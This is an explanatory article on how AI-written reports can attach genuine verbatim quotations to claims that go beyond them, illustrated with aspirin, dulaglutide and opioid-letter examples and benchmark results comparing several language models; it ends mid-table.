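# Overstated claims attached to accurate quotations in AI-written reports

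## What can still be wrong when every quotation is genuine?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. People use these models to answer questions, summarize papers and draft reports. A model that relies only on its training data sometimes makes baseless claims, and it has no information beyond that data. The common remedy is grounding, in which software finds documents on the topic and the model writes from them and cites them. A deep research agent is a larger system of this kind that searches for documents, reads them and writes a long report with citations.

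A report can cite evidence as broadly as a whole document or as narrowly as a quotation. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on systems that generate text with evidence. In 43% of the papers the evidence is a whole document, and in 40% it is a paragraph. Only 13% of the papers aim at quoting. Quotations are appealing because readers can check a sentence against the relevant words beside it, without opening a hundred-page clinical guideline.

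A model can quote a source exactly and still make a claim that goes further than the quotation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models questions about heart disease and diabetes and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

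Here and below, a claim is a sentence or part of a sentence that asserts something checkable. Claims can be hard to identify. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins with a citation right after the word "tallest", where the underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A single sentence can also make several claims, and a source may support only some of them. Many claims have no citation. In the deep research reports that *DEER* (2025) evaluated, only 62.5% of the checkable claims had an explicit citation marker.

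An evidence span is a passage of source text that a writer offers to support a claim, and a quotation is an evidence span copied word for word. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) instructs models to pick the shortest passages that directly support the claim and copy them character for character, including any mistakes in the original.

Someone then has to compare the claims with the evidence. There are usually too many pairs for people to read, so researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first model's text. The judge in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) receives a cited passage from a report and the content of the cited web page. It returns 1 if the page supports the facts in the passage, and 0 if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves them unverifiable.

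### Four questions about one citation

Asking whether a citation is "good" runs together four questions that need different tools:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the source contain the quoted words?
3. Do the quoted words support the claim?
4. Does the source as a whole support the claim?

A program can usually check whether a source exists by looking it up, and it can check whether the quoted words appear there by searching the text. Checking whether the evidence supports the claim is harder, because a person or program has to understand both.

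Support is also easy to confuse with relevance. A passage about aspirin in pregnancy is relevant to every claim about aspirin in pregnancy, including the false ones. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) asks human and LLM judges to score separately whether a citation supports the claim and whether it is relevant. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* also has separate criteria, but their wording overlaps. Its judges disagreed about relevance most often when sources were on the right topic but had the wrong facts.

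A quotation can also fully support a claim that the rest of the source qualifies. *Aspirin Use to Prevent Preeclampsia and Related Morbidity and Mortality* (2021) is a statement from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues recommendations on preventive care. Preeclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure. The statement contains the sentence "Pregnant persons with 1 or more high-risk factors should receive low-dose aspirin." Suppose a report makes exactly that claim and quotes the sentence. The quotation supports every point, but elsewhere the statement limits its recommendation to people who have had no adverse effects from low-dose aspirin and have no contraindications to it. A reader with an aspirin allergy would want to know about that limit, which the quotation omits.

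Whether a judge catches this depends on what text it is given. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares a cited two-sentence passage with the full text of the source page, and one of its five verdicts, "Amplified", covers claims that come from the source but omit a critical qualifier. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used is given only the user's question, the claim and the quotations, so it could not detect a restriction three paragraphs away. But a judge given the whole page may pass a claim when the quotation supports only half of it, because the other half is elsewhere on the page. That verdict is reasonable for the source, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the quotation. Support rates from the two kinds of judge therefore measure different things, and comparing them directly would be misleading.

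### What a verbatim check can settle

A verbatim check automatically tests whether the quoted words occur in the cited source. The simplest version searches the source text for the quotation as an unbroken string of characters, like the search function in a word processor.

Plain matching fails over a difference as small as a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, so Zhang and colleagues also accept two looser kinds of match. For a "normalized" match, the program converts both texts to lower case, makes quotation marks and dashes uniform, reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to one space, and removes list bullets, table markup and the guideline's own reference numbers. Then it searches again. An "elided" match allows the quotation to skip material with an ellipsis, as long as the pieces on either side all occur in the cited section in their original order. The program ignores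 pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

This test is useful and easy to run. It gives the same result every time, and it catches invented and garbled quotations. But passing it guarantees little, even about the quotation itself. The USPSTF statement reports that pooled results "were not statistically significant for placental abruption", a complication in which the placenta separates too early. The quotation "Pooled results were … statistically significant for placental abruption" would pass as an elided match, because both pieces appear in the source in that order. A quotation that began just after the "not", at "statistically significant", would pass as an exact match. Elided matches were at least uncommon in the test by Zhang and colleagues, where they accounted for at most 7.3% of any model's citations.

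The larger limit is that the check doesn't cover the claim. It tests only whether the source contains the quoted words, so it can't settle either question about support. A sentence about knee surgery would still pass if it were followed by a genuine quotation about aspirin.

### An aspirin claim and its quotation

One of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues print shows how small the gap can be. In an answer by claude-opus-5, one sentence recommends counseling a woman about daily low-dose aspirin to lower her risk of preeclampsia, and it gives a time to start, 12 weeks into pregnancy. The quotation beside it is genuine and comes from the 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure. Here are the two, piece by piece:

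| Words in the claim | Words in the quotation | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| "She" | none | No, but the user's question may identify her |
| "should also be counseled about" | "should be counseled about the benefits of" | Yes |
| "low-dose aspirin 81 mg daily" | "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" | Yes |
| "started from 12 weeks' gestation" | none | No |
| "to reduce her risk of preeclampsia" | "to reduce the risk of preeclampsia and its sequelae" | Yes |

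The quotation mentions the "sequelae", or later consequences, of the disorder, and the claim does not. This is harmless, because a claim may always be weaker than its evidence. The missing "she" is mostly harmless too. The quotation starts mid-sentence and so leaves out who should get the counseling, but the judge may use the user's question to identify the patient, and it is instructed not to penalize a claim for a condition that the question already supplies.

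The remaining point is the starting time, and the quotation gives no evidence about it. The pair therefore counts as partial support, meaning that the evidence span establishes some of the claim's points but not all. Full support would require it to establish every point, and no support would mean it established none. Without the five words about the starting time, the claim would have full support.

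Quoting the rest of the sentence would not have supported the starting time for aspirin. The pocket edition in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* prints the full recommendation, which covers people with hypertension who are planning a pregnancy or become pregnant, but gives no starting time. The guideline gives one a few pages later, where its explanatory text describes aspirin as reducing the risk of preeclampsia when people take it from 12 weeks of gestation. The source therefore supports the starting time even though the quoted words don't, and a second short quotation from the later passage would have shown this.

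### Support and truth

The starting time also happens to be sound advice. The USPSTF statement recommends starting after 12 weeks, and reports that two American societies of obstetric specialists advise starting between 12 and 28 weeks, ideally before 16. The American Heart Association's patient sheet, *Aspirin During Pregnancy* (2025), also gives 12 weeks. Guidelines vary a little internationally, and *Appraisal of clinical practice guidelines and consensus statements on aspirin in pregnancy*, a systematic review, found that they generally advise starting at 11 or 12 weeks.

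So a claim can be true even if its quotation doesn't support it, but the reader can't tell from the quotation whether it is. If the model had written "20 weeks" instead of "12 weeks", the same quotation would have appeared beside the sentence and passed the verbatim check, and only one number in the table above would be different.

Conversely, a claim can be supported by its quotation but false or out of date. *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline* reports that the 2017 edition of the American guideline cautioned against routine early lowering of blood pressure in patients with bleeding inside the brain who arrive with a systolic pressure (the upper number of a reading) between 150 and 220. The 2025 edition recommends lowering it in those patients to between 130 and 140 for at least seven days. An AI system with the 2017 edition still in its library could quote the old caution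 exactly and make a claim that matched it. The answer to all four questions would be yes, but the advice would be the opposite of the current recommendation.

Researchers who measure support usually choose not to measure truth. The rating instructions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tell raters to ignore whether the source document is correct or trustworthy and to judge only whether the text represents it accurately, leaving source quality to a separate evaluation. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish verifiability from clinical correctness. So although claude-opus-5 scored 37.1% on support, the other 62.9% of its claims could still be medically correct, and a model with a perfect score could still be repeating an obsolete guideline.

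### Names for the gap

A shortfall is any gap between what a claim asserts and what its evidence span supports. Shortfalls come in two basic forms, depending on whether the evidence span makes the point at all.

If the claim makes a point that the evidence span never addresses, the shortfall is an addition. The aspirin claim's starting time is an example. The added point may come from another part of the source or from the model's memory, or it may have no basis, and readers can't tell which from the claim and the span alone. The judge's instructions in the study by Zhang and colleagues describe an addition as a gap in coverage and explicitly not as dishonesty, which seems fair given how the aspirin case turns out.

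A claim overstates its evidence span when the span does make the point but the claim makes it broader, stronger or more causal. The USPSTF statement says that pregnant people with two or more moderate risk factors "may also benefit" from low-dose aspirin, and adds that the evidence for this group is less certain. A report that quoted this sentence and claimed that these people do benefit would be overstating it. The quotation addresses the right people, drug and outcome, but the claim turns a possibility into a fact by dropping the word "may".

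## In what ways can a claim say more than its quotation?

A research finding has several parts: population, intervention and dose, comparison, outcome, duration, relation (an association or a cause) and certainty. A claim can get one of these wrong while matching the quotation on the rest. The way the quotation fails to support the claim depends mostly on which part differs and whether the quotation mentions that part at all.

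Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by language models with the scientific texts behind them, and they print some of the pairs. One original reports that among adults with obesity, bariatric (weight-loss) surgery "was associated with a significantly lower incidence" of obesity-related cancer and cancer deaths, compared with no surgery. The sentence fills most of the slots, but it gives no duration. Here are some claims that a report could put beside it, all invented for illustration:

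| Claim | Difference from the quotation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Among adults with obesity, surgery was associated with less obesity-related cancer within five years. | A figure in the empty duration slot | Addition |
| Among adults, surgery was associated with less obesity-related cancer. | "With obesity" is missing | Wider scope |
| Among adults with obesity, surgery prevented obesity-related cancer. | A cause in place of an association | Causal upgrade |
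| Among adults with obesity, surgery is associated with less obesity-related cancer. | "Is" in place of "was" | Past tense made present |
| Adults with obesity should have surgery to avoid cancer. | An instruction in place of a result | Description made advice |

This finding contains no hedge that a claim could omit. When a quotation does contain one, like the "may" in the USPSTF statement, omitting it makes the claim more certain than the quotation. Guidelines also use a separate scale of wording to show how firmly a panel recommends something. Changing "is reasonable" to "should" makes the recommendation stronger, even if the claim describes the evidence correctly.

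Real summaries often change several parts of a claim at once. Another abstract in the set reports that, among women who had gestational diabetes, a form that begins in pregnancy, each additional "optimal modifiable factor" was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes later. ChatGPT-4o's summary says that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This changes the past tense to the present and turns an association into a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee list the pair as a change of tense because they have no category for causes.

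DeepSeek's summary of the surgery abstract is a much milder case. It keeps the population, the comparison and the association, and the main change is from "was associated" to "is associated". Whether this counts as an error at all depends on which changes to a sentence preserve its truth.

### Why widening a group usually fails

Leaving out a detail can make a claim safer by making it weaker. If some tall boys laugh, then some boys laugh. *The Logical Form of Determiners* gives the same pattern with "some men run", which implies that some things run. The inference fails with "every" and "no", because what is true of the tall boys may not be true of the short ones.

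Less obviously, "most tall boys laugh" doesn't imply "most boys laugh" either. *Monotonicity and reasoning with determiners* describes a case where all the tall boys laugh, none of the others do, and most boys aren't tall. If three of ten boys are tall and only those three laugh, then most tall boys laugh, but only 30% of all the boys do.

Medical findings are usually closer to "most" than to "some". Many are averages, which have the same problem. If a drug lowers average blood pressure in people over 60, it may not have the same effect on the average among all adults, because younger adults might not respond.

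A claim can often describe an outcome more broadly than its quotation does. For example, a quotation that most patients lost at least five kilograms supports the claim that most patients lost weight. But "no" is again an exception, because a quotation that no patients had severe bleeding doesn't support the claim that no patients bled. This matters for safety claims, which often amount to "no" statements even when they don't use the word.

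A claim can also safely be less certain than its quotation, but not more certain. A quotation that a drug reduces strokes supports the claim that it may reduce them, but a quotation that it "may" reduce them doesn't support the claim that it does.

A detail that a writer can safely omit from a report of one trial can become essential once the sentence is in the present tense. "In one trial, the drug beat placebo in teenagers with diabetes" asserts only that such a trial exists, so if a writer deletes "in teenagers with diabetes", the sentence is vaguer but still true. "The drug beats placebo in teenagers with diabetes" is a statement about such teenagers in general, and deleting the same words extends the result to everybody.

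Generics, which are statements about a category that don't specify how many of its members they cover, are a further complication. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and note that scientists often write this way. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. Widening the group is harmless only if the writer meant "some", and readers can't tell from the sentence whether that was the intended meaning.

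### The dulaglutide summary, slot by slot

A trial tested dulaglutide, an injected drug for type 2 diabetes, in 154 youths aged 10 to 17. The abstract's conclusion is a long sentence that specifies nearly every detail of the finding. When Peters and Chin-Yee had LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarize the abstract, its summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

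The claim describes almost the same population as the original conclusion. That conclusion specifies youths treated "with or without metformin or basal insulin", two other diabetes drugs. Dropping this condition loses little, because it covers patients both on and off those drugs. The trial also required a body-mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) above the 85th percentile, but the abstract's conclusion had already left that out before the model wrote its claim.

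The dose is missing. The conclusion gives two, 0.75 mg and 1.5 mg once a week, and the summary gives none.

The claim also drops the comparison by changing "superior to placebo" to "effective", so a reader can't tell that the trial compared the drug with an inactive injection rather than another treatment a doctor might prescribe. "Effective" is arguably a fair word for the results. Average glycated hemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over the previous few months, fell by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points in the two dulaglutide groups and rose by 0.6 points with placebo. But those figures are elsewhere in the abstract, and a reader who had only the conclusion couldn't judge the size of the benefit.

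The summary changes the reported outcome in two ways. It omits the conclusion's finding of no effect on BMI, so a reader who knows that related drugs cause weight loss may well assume that this one did too. It also adds "safe", although the conclusion doesn't mention safety. The abstract's results do report that digestive side effects were more common with dulaglutide than with placebo, and that the overall safety profile was consistent with that in adults. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a trial of 154 people can easily miss a harm that affects one patient in a thousand.

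The duration, 26 weeks, has disappeared from a sentence about a disease that people usually have for many years.

The claim does not overstate the causal relation. The drug is the cause of the improvement in both sentences, and the trial assigned its participants at random, which is the usual justification for a causal claim.

Neither sentence expresses uncertainty, but the claim changes "was superior" to "is effective". "Treatment option" is also close to advice, and Peters and Chin-Yee classify a very similar phrase that way. In their example, the abstract described a procedure on leg veins that "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek called it a safe and effective treatment option.

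Peters and Chin-Yee worry that shifts like these could lead practitioners to use unsafe treatments. In the dulaglutide case, the word "safe" makes this plausible, and the missing dose and duration add to the risk.

A faithful summary doesn't have to be longer than an overstated one. "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes" has 18 words, the same as the model's version. It omits the doses and the BMI result, but the conclusion still fully supports it.

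### Two ways of sorting the failures

Zhang and colleagues' LLM judge first separates "unsupported additions" from overstatements, then sorts the overstatements into three kinds. In "scope inflation", the claim covers a wider population than the quotation does. In "strength inflation", the claim drops a hedge or strengthens a recommendation. In "causal upgrade", the claim asserts causation where the quotation uses a word of association.

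One of their examples, from the model glm-5.2, is a claim about two statins, atorvastatin and rosuvastatin. It gives doses for both and a reduction of at least 50% in LDL cholesterol, but the quotation has none of these numbers. The quotation also states that the drugs can achieve large reductions and that they are preferred for patients at high risk. A subtler difference is that the claim joins these two facts with "as" instead of "and", which makes the first the reason for the second.

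An addition and an overstatement can look alike to a reader. If a report quoted the USPSTF recommendation of aspirin for pregnant people with high-risk factors and claimed that all pregnant people should take it, the judge should call the error scope inflation. If the report instead claimed that pregnant people over 40 should take it, the judge should call the error an addition, because the claim replaces the quoted condition with one the quotation never mentions. Both claims extend the recommendation to people it doesn't cover.

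The judge gives each claim only one label. If a claim both adds to its quotation and overstates it, the judge records the overstatement. If several types of overstatement apply, it records the first in the order causal, scope, strength. This should, if anything, lower the count of additions, but they are still by far the most common type.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, by contrast, two experts read each original and each summary and recorded whether its conclusions included a generic, a present-tense result or a recommendation. A summary counted as overgeneralized if it had at least one of these and the original had none. This method is practical for thousands of summaries because no one has to pair up individual sentences. But if an abstract has even one present-tense conclusion, its summary can never count as overgeneralized, however much broader the summary is.

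| Change | Zhang and colleagues | Peters and Chin-Yee |
|---|---|---|
| New point, absent from the evidence | Unsupported addition | No category |
| Specific group to whole category | Scope inflation, if the quotation states the narrower group | Generic |
| Hedge dropped or recommendation strengthened | Strength inflation | No category |
| Association to cause | Causal upgrade | No category |
| Past tense to present | No category | Present tense |
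| Result to advice | Probably an addition, if the quotation recommends nothing | Action guiding |

The two lists overlap only partly. Zhang and colleagues would class a change from "was associated with lower risk" to "lowered the risk" as a causal upgrade, but it could pass Peters and Chin-Yee's test because it stays in the past tense. Missing durations and doses fit badly in both schemes. Zhang and colleagues define scope inflation by population and eligibility, so their scheme has no obvious label for the omission of the 26 weeks from the dulaglutide summary, although Peters and Chin-Yee's would flag that sentence for its change of tense.

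A flagged generalization may still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard and did not assess whether the evidence might justify a broader conclusion. Sometimes it does, and readers want to know what a result means for them now. Conclusions that draw on several sources are harder to check this way, because no single text contains all the evidence for them.

### Quotations out of context

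Comparing a claim with its quotation can't reveal a limit that is elsewhere in the source, as with the aspirin contraindications.

The best-known medical example is a letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". A report could quote the title to support a claim in the same words, but the letter's evidence is narrower. The letter is only five sentences long, and its first sentence restricts the data to hospitalized patients. Of the 39,946 patients monitored, 11,882 received at least one narcotic, and the records showed four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. The letter gives no doses or lengths of treatment and doesn't mention any follow-up after patients went home, so it provides very little evidence about people who take opioids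 for months for chronic pain.

Many later writers cited a 1980 letter on opioid addiction for more than it showed. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for 11 other letters that the journal published around the same time. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) used it to argue that people given opioids seldom became addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not note that the letter's patients were in hospital. Leung and colleagues don't report how many articles did both, but the totals imply at least 322, or just over half.

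Citations of the one-paragraph source rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s; the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* notes that they more than doubled in 1996. Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. A count of citations can't establish that by itself, and this one covers all citations, not only quotations. Still, the case shows how easily a limit stated in a source can be lost, even when the source is so short.

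Later accounts of the letter introduced errors of their own, some of them while describing its misuse:

- CBS News reported four addictions among nearly 40,000 patients "given powerful pain drugs". That is the number of patients monitored. Fewer than a third of them received a narcotic, so the rate was about one in 3,000 and not one in 10,000.
- A review article, *The opioid epidemic*, places the four cases "after leaving the hospital". This is an addition, and a bad one, because it makes the letter look like evidence about exactly the period that it doesn't cover.
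- *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that 439 authors cited the letter as proof that addiction was rare in long-term therapy. Leung and colleagues do mention long-term therapy in their conclusion, but their figure of 439 is for articles that called addiction rare in patients treated with opioids, with no duration given.

Omitting the nearby text can also reverse a quotation's meaning. The analysis by Leung and colleagues contains the words "the risk of addiction was low when opioids were prescribed for chronic pain". A report could quote these words exactly and claim that the risk was low. In the original, they come right after "physicians were told that", in a sentence about how the opioid crisis began.

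## How often do accurate quotations fail to support their claims?

Zhang and colleagues counted missing citations, garbled quotations and unsupported claims separately, so their results show how often an accurate quotation does not fully support its claim.

They used four American guidelines, on preventing cardiovascular disease (2019), high blood pressure (2025), cholesterol (2026) and diabetes (2026). They sampled 74 subsections and had gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, write three questions about each, for a total of 222: one about a fact, one about what the guideline recommends for a described patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. One question describes a 62-year-old man with obesity, diabetes and a blood pressure of 145/90, and asks how to classify the reading.

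A model can't quote a passage it never received, so differences in searching could have skewed the comparison. So the researchers had one model, deepseek-v4-flash, choose the relevant guideline sections in advance and gave the same sections to all fourteen models. In trials of this step, deepseek-v4-flash chose about four sections per question, which included the subsection the question was based on 92% of the time.

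The model is prompted to answer in two or three short sentences, using only the supplied sections. After each claim, it has to insert a marker that names a section and contains "a SHORT verbatim passage" from it. Each claim must be a complete sentence that makes sense without its marker. The capitals in "SHORT" are in the original prompt and may have encouraged some models to quote too little.

### From claims to full support

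The evaluation then puts each answer through five stages:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences, and an LLM filter keeps those that make at least one checkable clinical assertion. These sentences are the claims.
2. A citation covers the nearest claim before it. Claims with no citation of their own drop out here.
3. The program runs the verbatim check. A claim stays in if at least one of its quotations passes.
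4. The LLM judge decides how far the genuine quotations support the claim. Claims with at least partial support stay in.
5. Only claims with full support pass the last stage.

Zhang and colleagues call the share of all claims that pass the last stage the certified claim rate. Some of their other rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The verbatim compliance rate is the share of citations, not claims, that pass the verbatim check. The strict claim support rate is the percentage of claims with a genuine quotation that also have full support, and the lenient version also counts partial support. For claude-haiku-4.5, a small Anthropic model, the strict rate is 44.1% but the certified rate is only 24.9%, because over 40% of its claims have no genuine quotation.

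Here are the results for eight of the fourteen models, as percentages of each model's claims:

| Model | Claims | Covered | Verbatim | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
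| kimi-k3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| glm-4.7-flash | 631 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached genuine quotations to at least 90% of their claims, but their rates of full support ranged from 33% to 78%. Almost all of their claims that lacked full support had genuine quotations that only partly supported them. These models rarely used quotations that were irrelevant to the claim. Across all fourteen models, the judge found only two contradictions among the 7,049 claims with genuine quotations.

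General ability doesn't explain the ranking very well. The small gpt-5-mini did slightly better than gpt-5.4, and claude-opus-5 was less than one percentage point ahead of the smaller claude-sonnet-5.

The results also vary somewhat from run to run. Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole test twice, and claude-opus-5 fully supported 43.4% and 43.2% of its claims in the repeats. The published 37.1% comes from the first run, its lowest of the three. Over three runs, claude-opus-5 averaged 41.2% and gpt-5.4 averaged 78.4%, so the gap between them is much larger than the variation between runs.

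### Small models fail earlier

Many claims from the three small models at the bottom of the table never reached the judge, for reasons that differed between the models.

The oldest model, gpt-4.1-mini, tended to write its whole answer and then put all the citations at the end, where they cover only the last claim. If a citation can count for up to five preceding claims, the model's coverage rises from 49.6% to 86.3%, but a third of its citations still fail the verbatim check.

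Some answers by glm-4.7-flash had no citations at all. About a fifth of the citations it did provide contained altered or invented wording.

The problems with claude-haiku-4.5 are harder to see in the table. It often followed a cited claim with an uncited remark, such as one about the strength of the guideline's recommendation. It also wrote quoted evidence directly into its answers, so many sentences had little text left after the program removed the markers. Only 345 of its 792 sentences passed the claim filter, compared with 658 of 674 for claude-opus-5. Fewer than half of its quotations matched the source character for character, and only 69.0% passed even with the looser kinds of match.

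These are mostly failures to follow instructions, and a program can catch nearly all of them.

### Additions and overstatements

The judge also labels each shortfall as an addition or as one of three kinds of overstatement. The last row here adds up the results for all fourteen models:

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Additions | Wider scope | More strength | Causal upgrade | All overstatements |
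|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | 645 | 347 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 54 (8.4%) |
| gpt-5.4 | 527 | 98 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 24 (4.6%) |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 118 | 9 | 33 | 2 | 44 (7.2%) |
| All fourteen | 7,049 | 2,725 | 115 | 293 | 12 | 420 (6.0%) |

In about 87% of shortfalls, the claim adds something that isn't in the quotation. These additions also account for most of the difference between the best and worst of the models that quote reliably. More than half of claude-opus-5's claims add something to their quotations, compared with about a fifth of those by gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.8-flash.

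Overstatement rates vary much less than support rates and don't follow them closely. By this count, gemini-3.8-flash overstated its quotations almost as often as claude-opus-5 did, although its rate of full support was twice as high. Which of the two overstated more depends on the judge. On the same claims, gpt-5-mini found 37 overstatements by claude-opus-5 and 56 by gemini-3.8-flash, while grok-4.3 found 27 and 55. So a reader who mainly worries about dropped hedges and widened groups can't choose a model by its support rate.

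The 6% figure probably excludes some claims that overstate the guidelines themselves, because a short quotation may omit the words that limit the finding. For instance, the aspirin quotation doesn't specify the patients. If the claim beside it had recommended aspirin for every pregnant woman, the judge should have recorded an addition.

Only 12 of 7,049 claims present an association as a cause. This is weak evidence about other kinds of source, such as research abstracts, because guidelines consist largely of recommendations, while abstracts often report associations.

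### Looking for the missing evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested how often an added point was in the guidelines after all. They took the claims that were only partly supported because of an addition and had deepseek-v4-flash search all the sections the answering model had received. It had to copy out one or more passages that together supported the whole claim, and the program then checked that those passages were genuine.

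For claude-opus-5, the search succeeded for 316 of 345 claims. Together with the 244 claims that already had full support, that makes 560 of 658, or 85.1%, a figure called the supported claim rate. The rate is 92.7% for gpt-5.4 and 92.2% for gemini-3.8-flash. The gap between claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4 therefore shrinks from 38 percentage points to less than 8.

Across all the models, the search found evidence in the guidelines for 2,453 claims, or 78% of the shortfalls. Most shortfalls in this test therefore came from quoting too little of the right text, and relatively few were claims that had no basis there.

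A program confirmed that the recovered passages were genuine, but only deepseek-v4-flash judged whether they supported the claims. It found support in at least 87% of cases for every model, so it may have been a little lenient. Even when the guideline contains the evidence, the answering model could have learned the point in training instead.

After this search, 98 claims by claude-opus-5 still lack support. Of these, 54 are overstatements, 31 are additions for which the search found no evidence, and 13 never had a genuine quotation. For gemini-3.8-flash, 44 of the 48 remaining claims are overstatements. The search didn't cover overstated claims, so another passage in the guideline might justify some of them. Still, if models learned to quote everything relevant, most of the remaining unsupported claims would probably be overstatements.

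Systems that cite pages instead of quoting them show similar results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked claims in chatbot answers against all the web pages the search returned. Many claims were not supported by the citation right after them but were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer or not cited at all. For ChatGPT, claims supported by uncited pages scored 3.33 for factual accuracy, almost as high as the 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* found that models given five documents cited only the first two 81.8% of the time.

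### Is the quotation just too short?

Whether a quotation supports its claim depends on which words are quoted as well as how many. The averages that Zhang and colleagues report work out to about 286 characters of genuine quotation per claim for claude-opus-5, 261 for gpt-5.4 and 216 for gemini-3.8-flash. Claude-opus-5 also made longer claims, but relative to their length it quoted about as much as gemini-3.8-flash, which had twice its rate of full support. In the aspirin example, a slightly longer quotation would still have left out the starting time.

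Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, studied the size of citations more directly. They divided long documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences, and four open models answered questions and cited the chunks by number. Among statements that cited a similar total amount of text, citation quality varied with chunk size. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, statements that cited about 19 sentences scored 0.398 out of 1 with two-sentence chunks and 0.677 with four-sentence chunks. Citation quality was usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences, and the correctness of the answers barely changed.

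One of their examples shows how this can happen. A model gives a correct answer about a man named Alberic III but cites only the sentence that names him. The relationship in question is in the surrounding sentences. A paragraph-length chunk keeps the name and the relationship together.

Part of this improvement may be automatic, since the score rewards chunks that contain something relevant, and longer chunks are more likely to do so. The models also pointed to numbered text, which is easier than copying it. But the result suggests that asking for the shortest possible evidence can make the evidence worse. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that strict support rose for every model when they changed their prompt to ask for quotations that support every point.

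### Longer claims have more to support

A long sentence usually makes more points than a short one, so it is harder to support fully. More than half of claude-opus-5's claims have at least 35 words, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. The prompt's limit of two or three sentences may partly explain the long sentences, since a model can only fit more points within that limit by putting more into each sentence.

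Zhang and colleagues therefore compared claims of similar length. These are the shares with full support, among claims that have a genuine quotation:

| Model | Under 25 words | 25–34 words | 35 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 81.0% | 76.4% | 72.1% |
| claude-opus-5 | 59.3% | 42.6% | 28.1% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 68.8% | 56.1% | 25.3% |

Longer claims have full support less often, especially those by the two Claude models. But even the longest claims by gpt-5.4 have full support more often than the shortest claims by claude-opus-5. If claude-opus-5 had written the same mix of lengths as gpt-5.4 and kept its own rate of full support in each length column, its overall rate would have risen from 37.8% to about 45%, still far below gpt-5.4's 76.9%. Word count therefore explains roughly a sixth of the gap, but it is a crude measure, because a 20-word sentence about drug doses can easily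 contain more checkable points than a 40-word sentence about lifestyle.

Because each sentence was scored as a whole, a rate of 37.1% doesn't mean that 63% of the medical content lacked support. The aspirin sentence counted as a failure even though its quotation supported nearly all of it.

### Less favorable settings

Zhang and colleagues describe their setup as close to the best case for the models. The questions came from the guidelines, so each had an answer, and the models usually had the right section to work from. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions and approved nearly all of them, but clinicians in practice will also ask vague questions, or questions that no guideline answers. The test covers only four guidelines, all on closely related conditions and written in the same careful style.

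Other tests use harder tasks, though most check citations to whole documents and don't ask for quotations. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four models answer 500 biomedical questions from abstracts returned by a search. They checked each citation with a small classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. With three or five abstracts per question, the cited abstract supported the claim in only 27–41% of claim-citation pairs, and the rate fell further with more abstracts. Supplying the correct documents improved the answers but hardly improved the citations. Like the recovery test, this suggests that much of the problem arises when the model writes and cites rather than during the search.

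Citing the wrong paper altogether is much more common when models have to find their own sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave AI agents unsolved research questions in biomedicine and judged their citations against the title and abstract of each cited paper. These are the results for citations to papers that exist:

| Model | Citations | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper |
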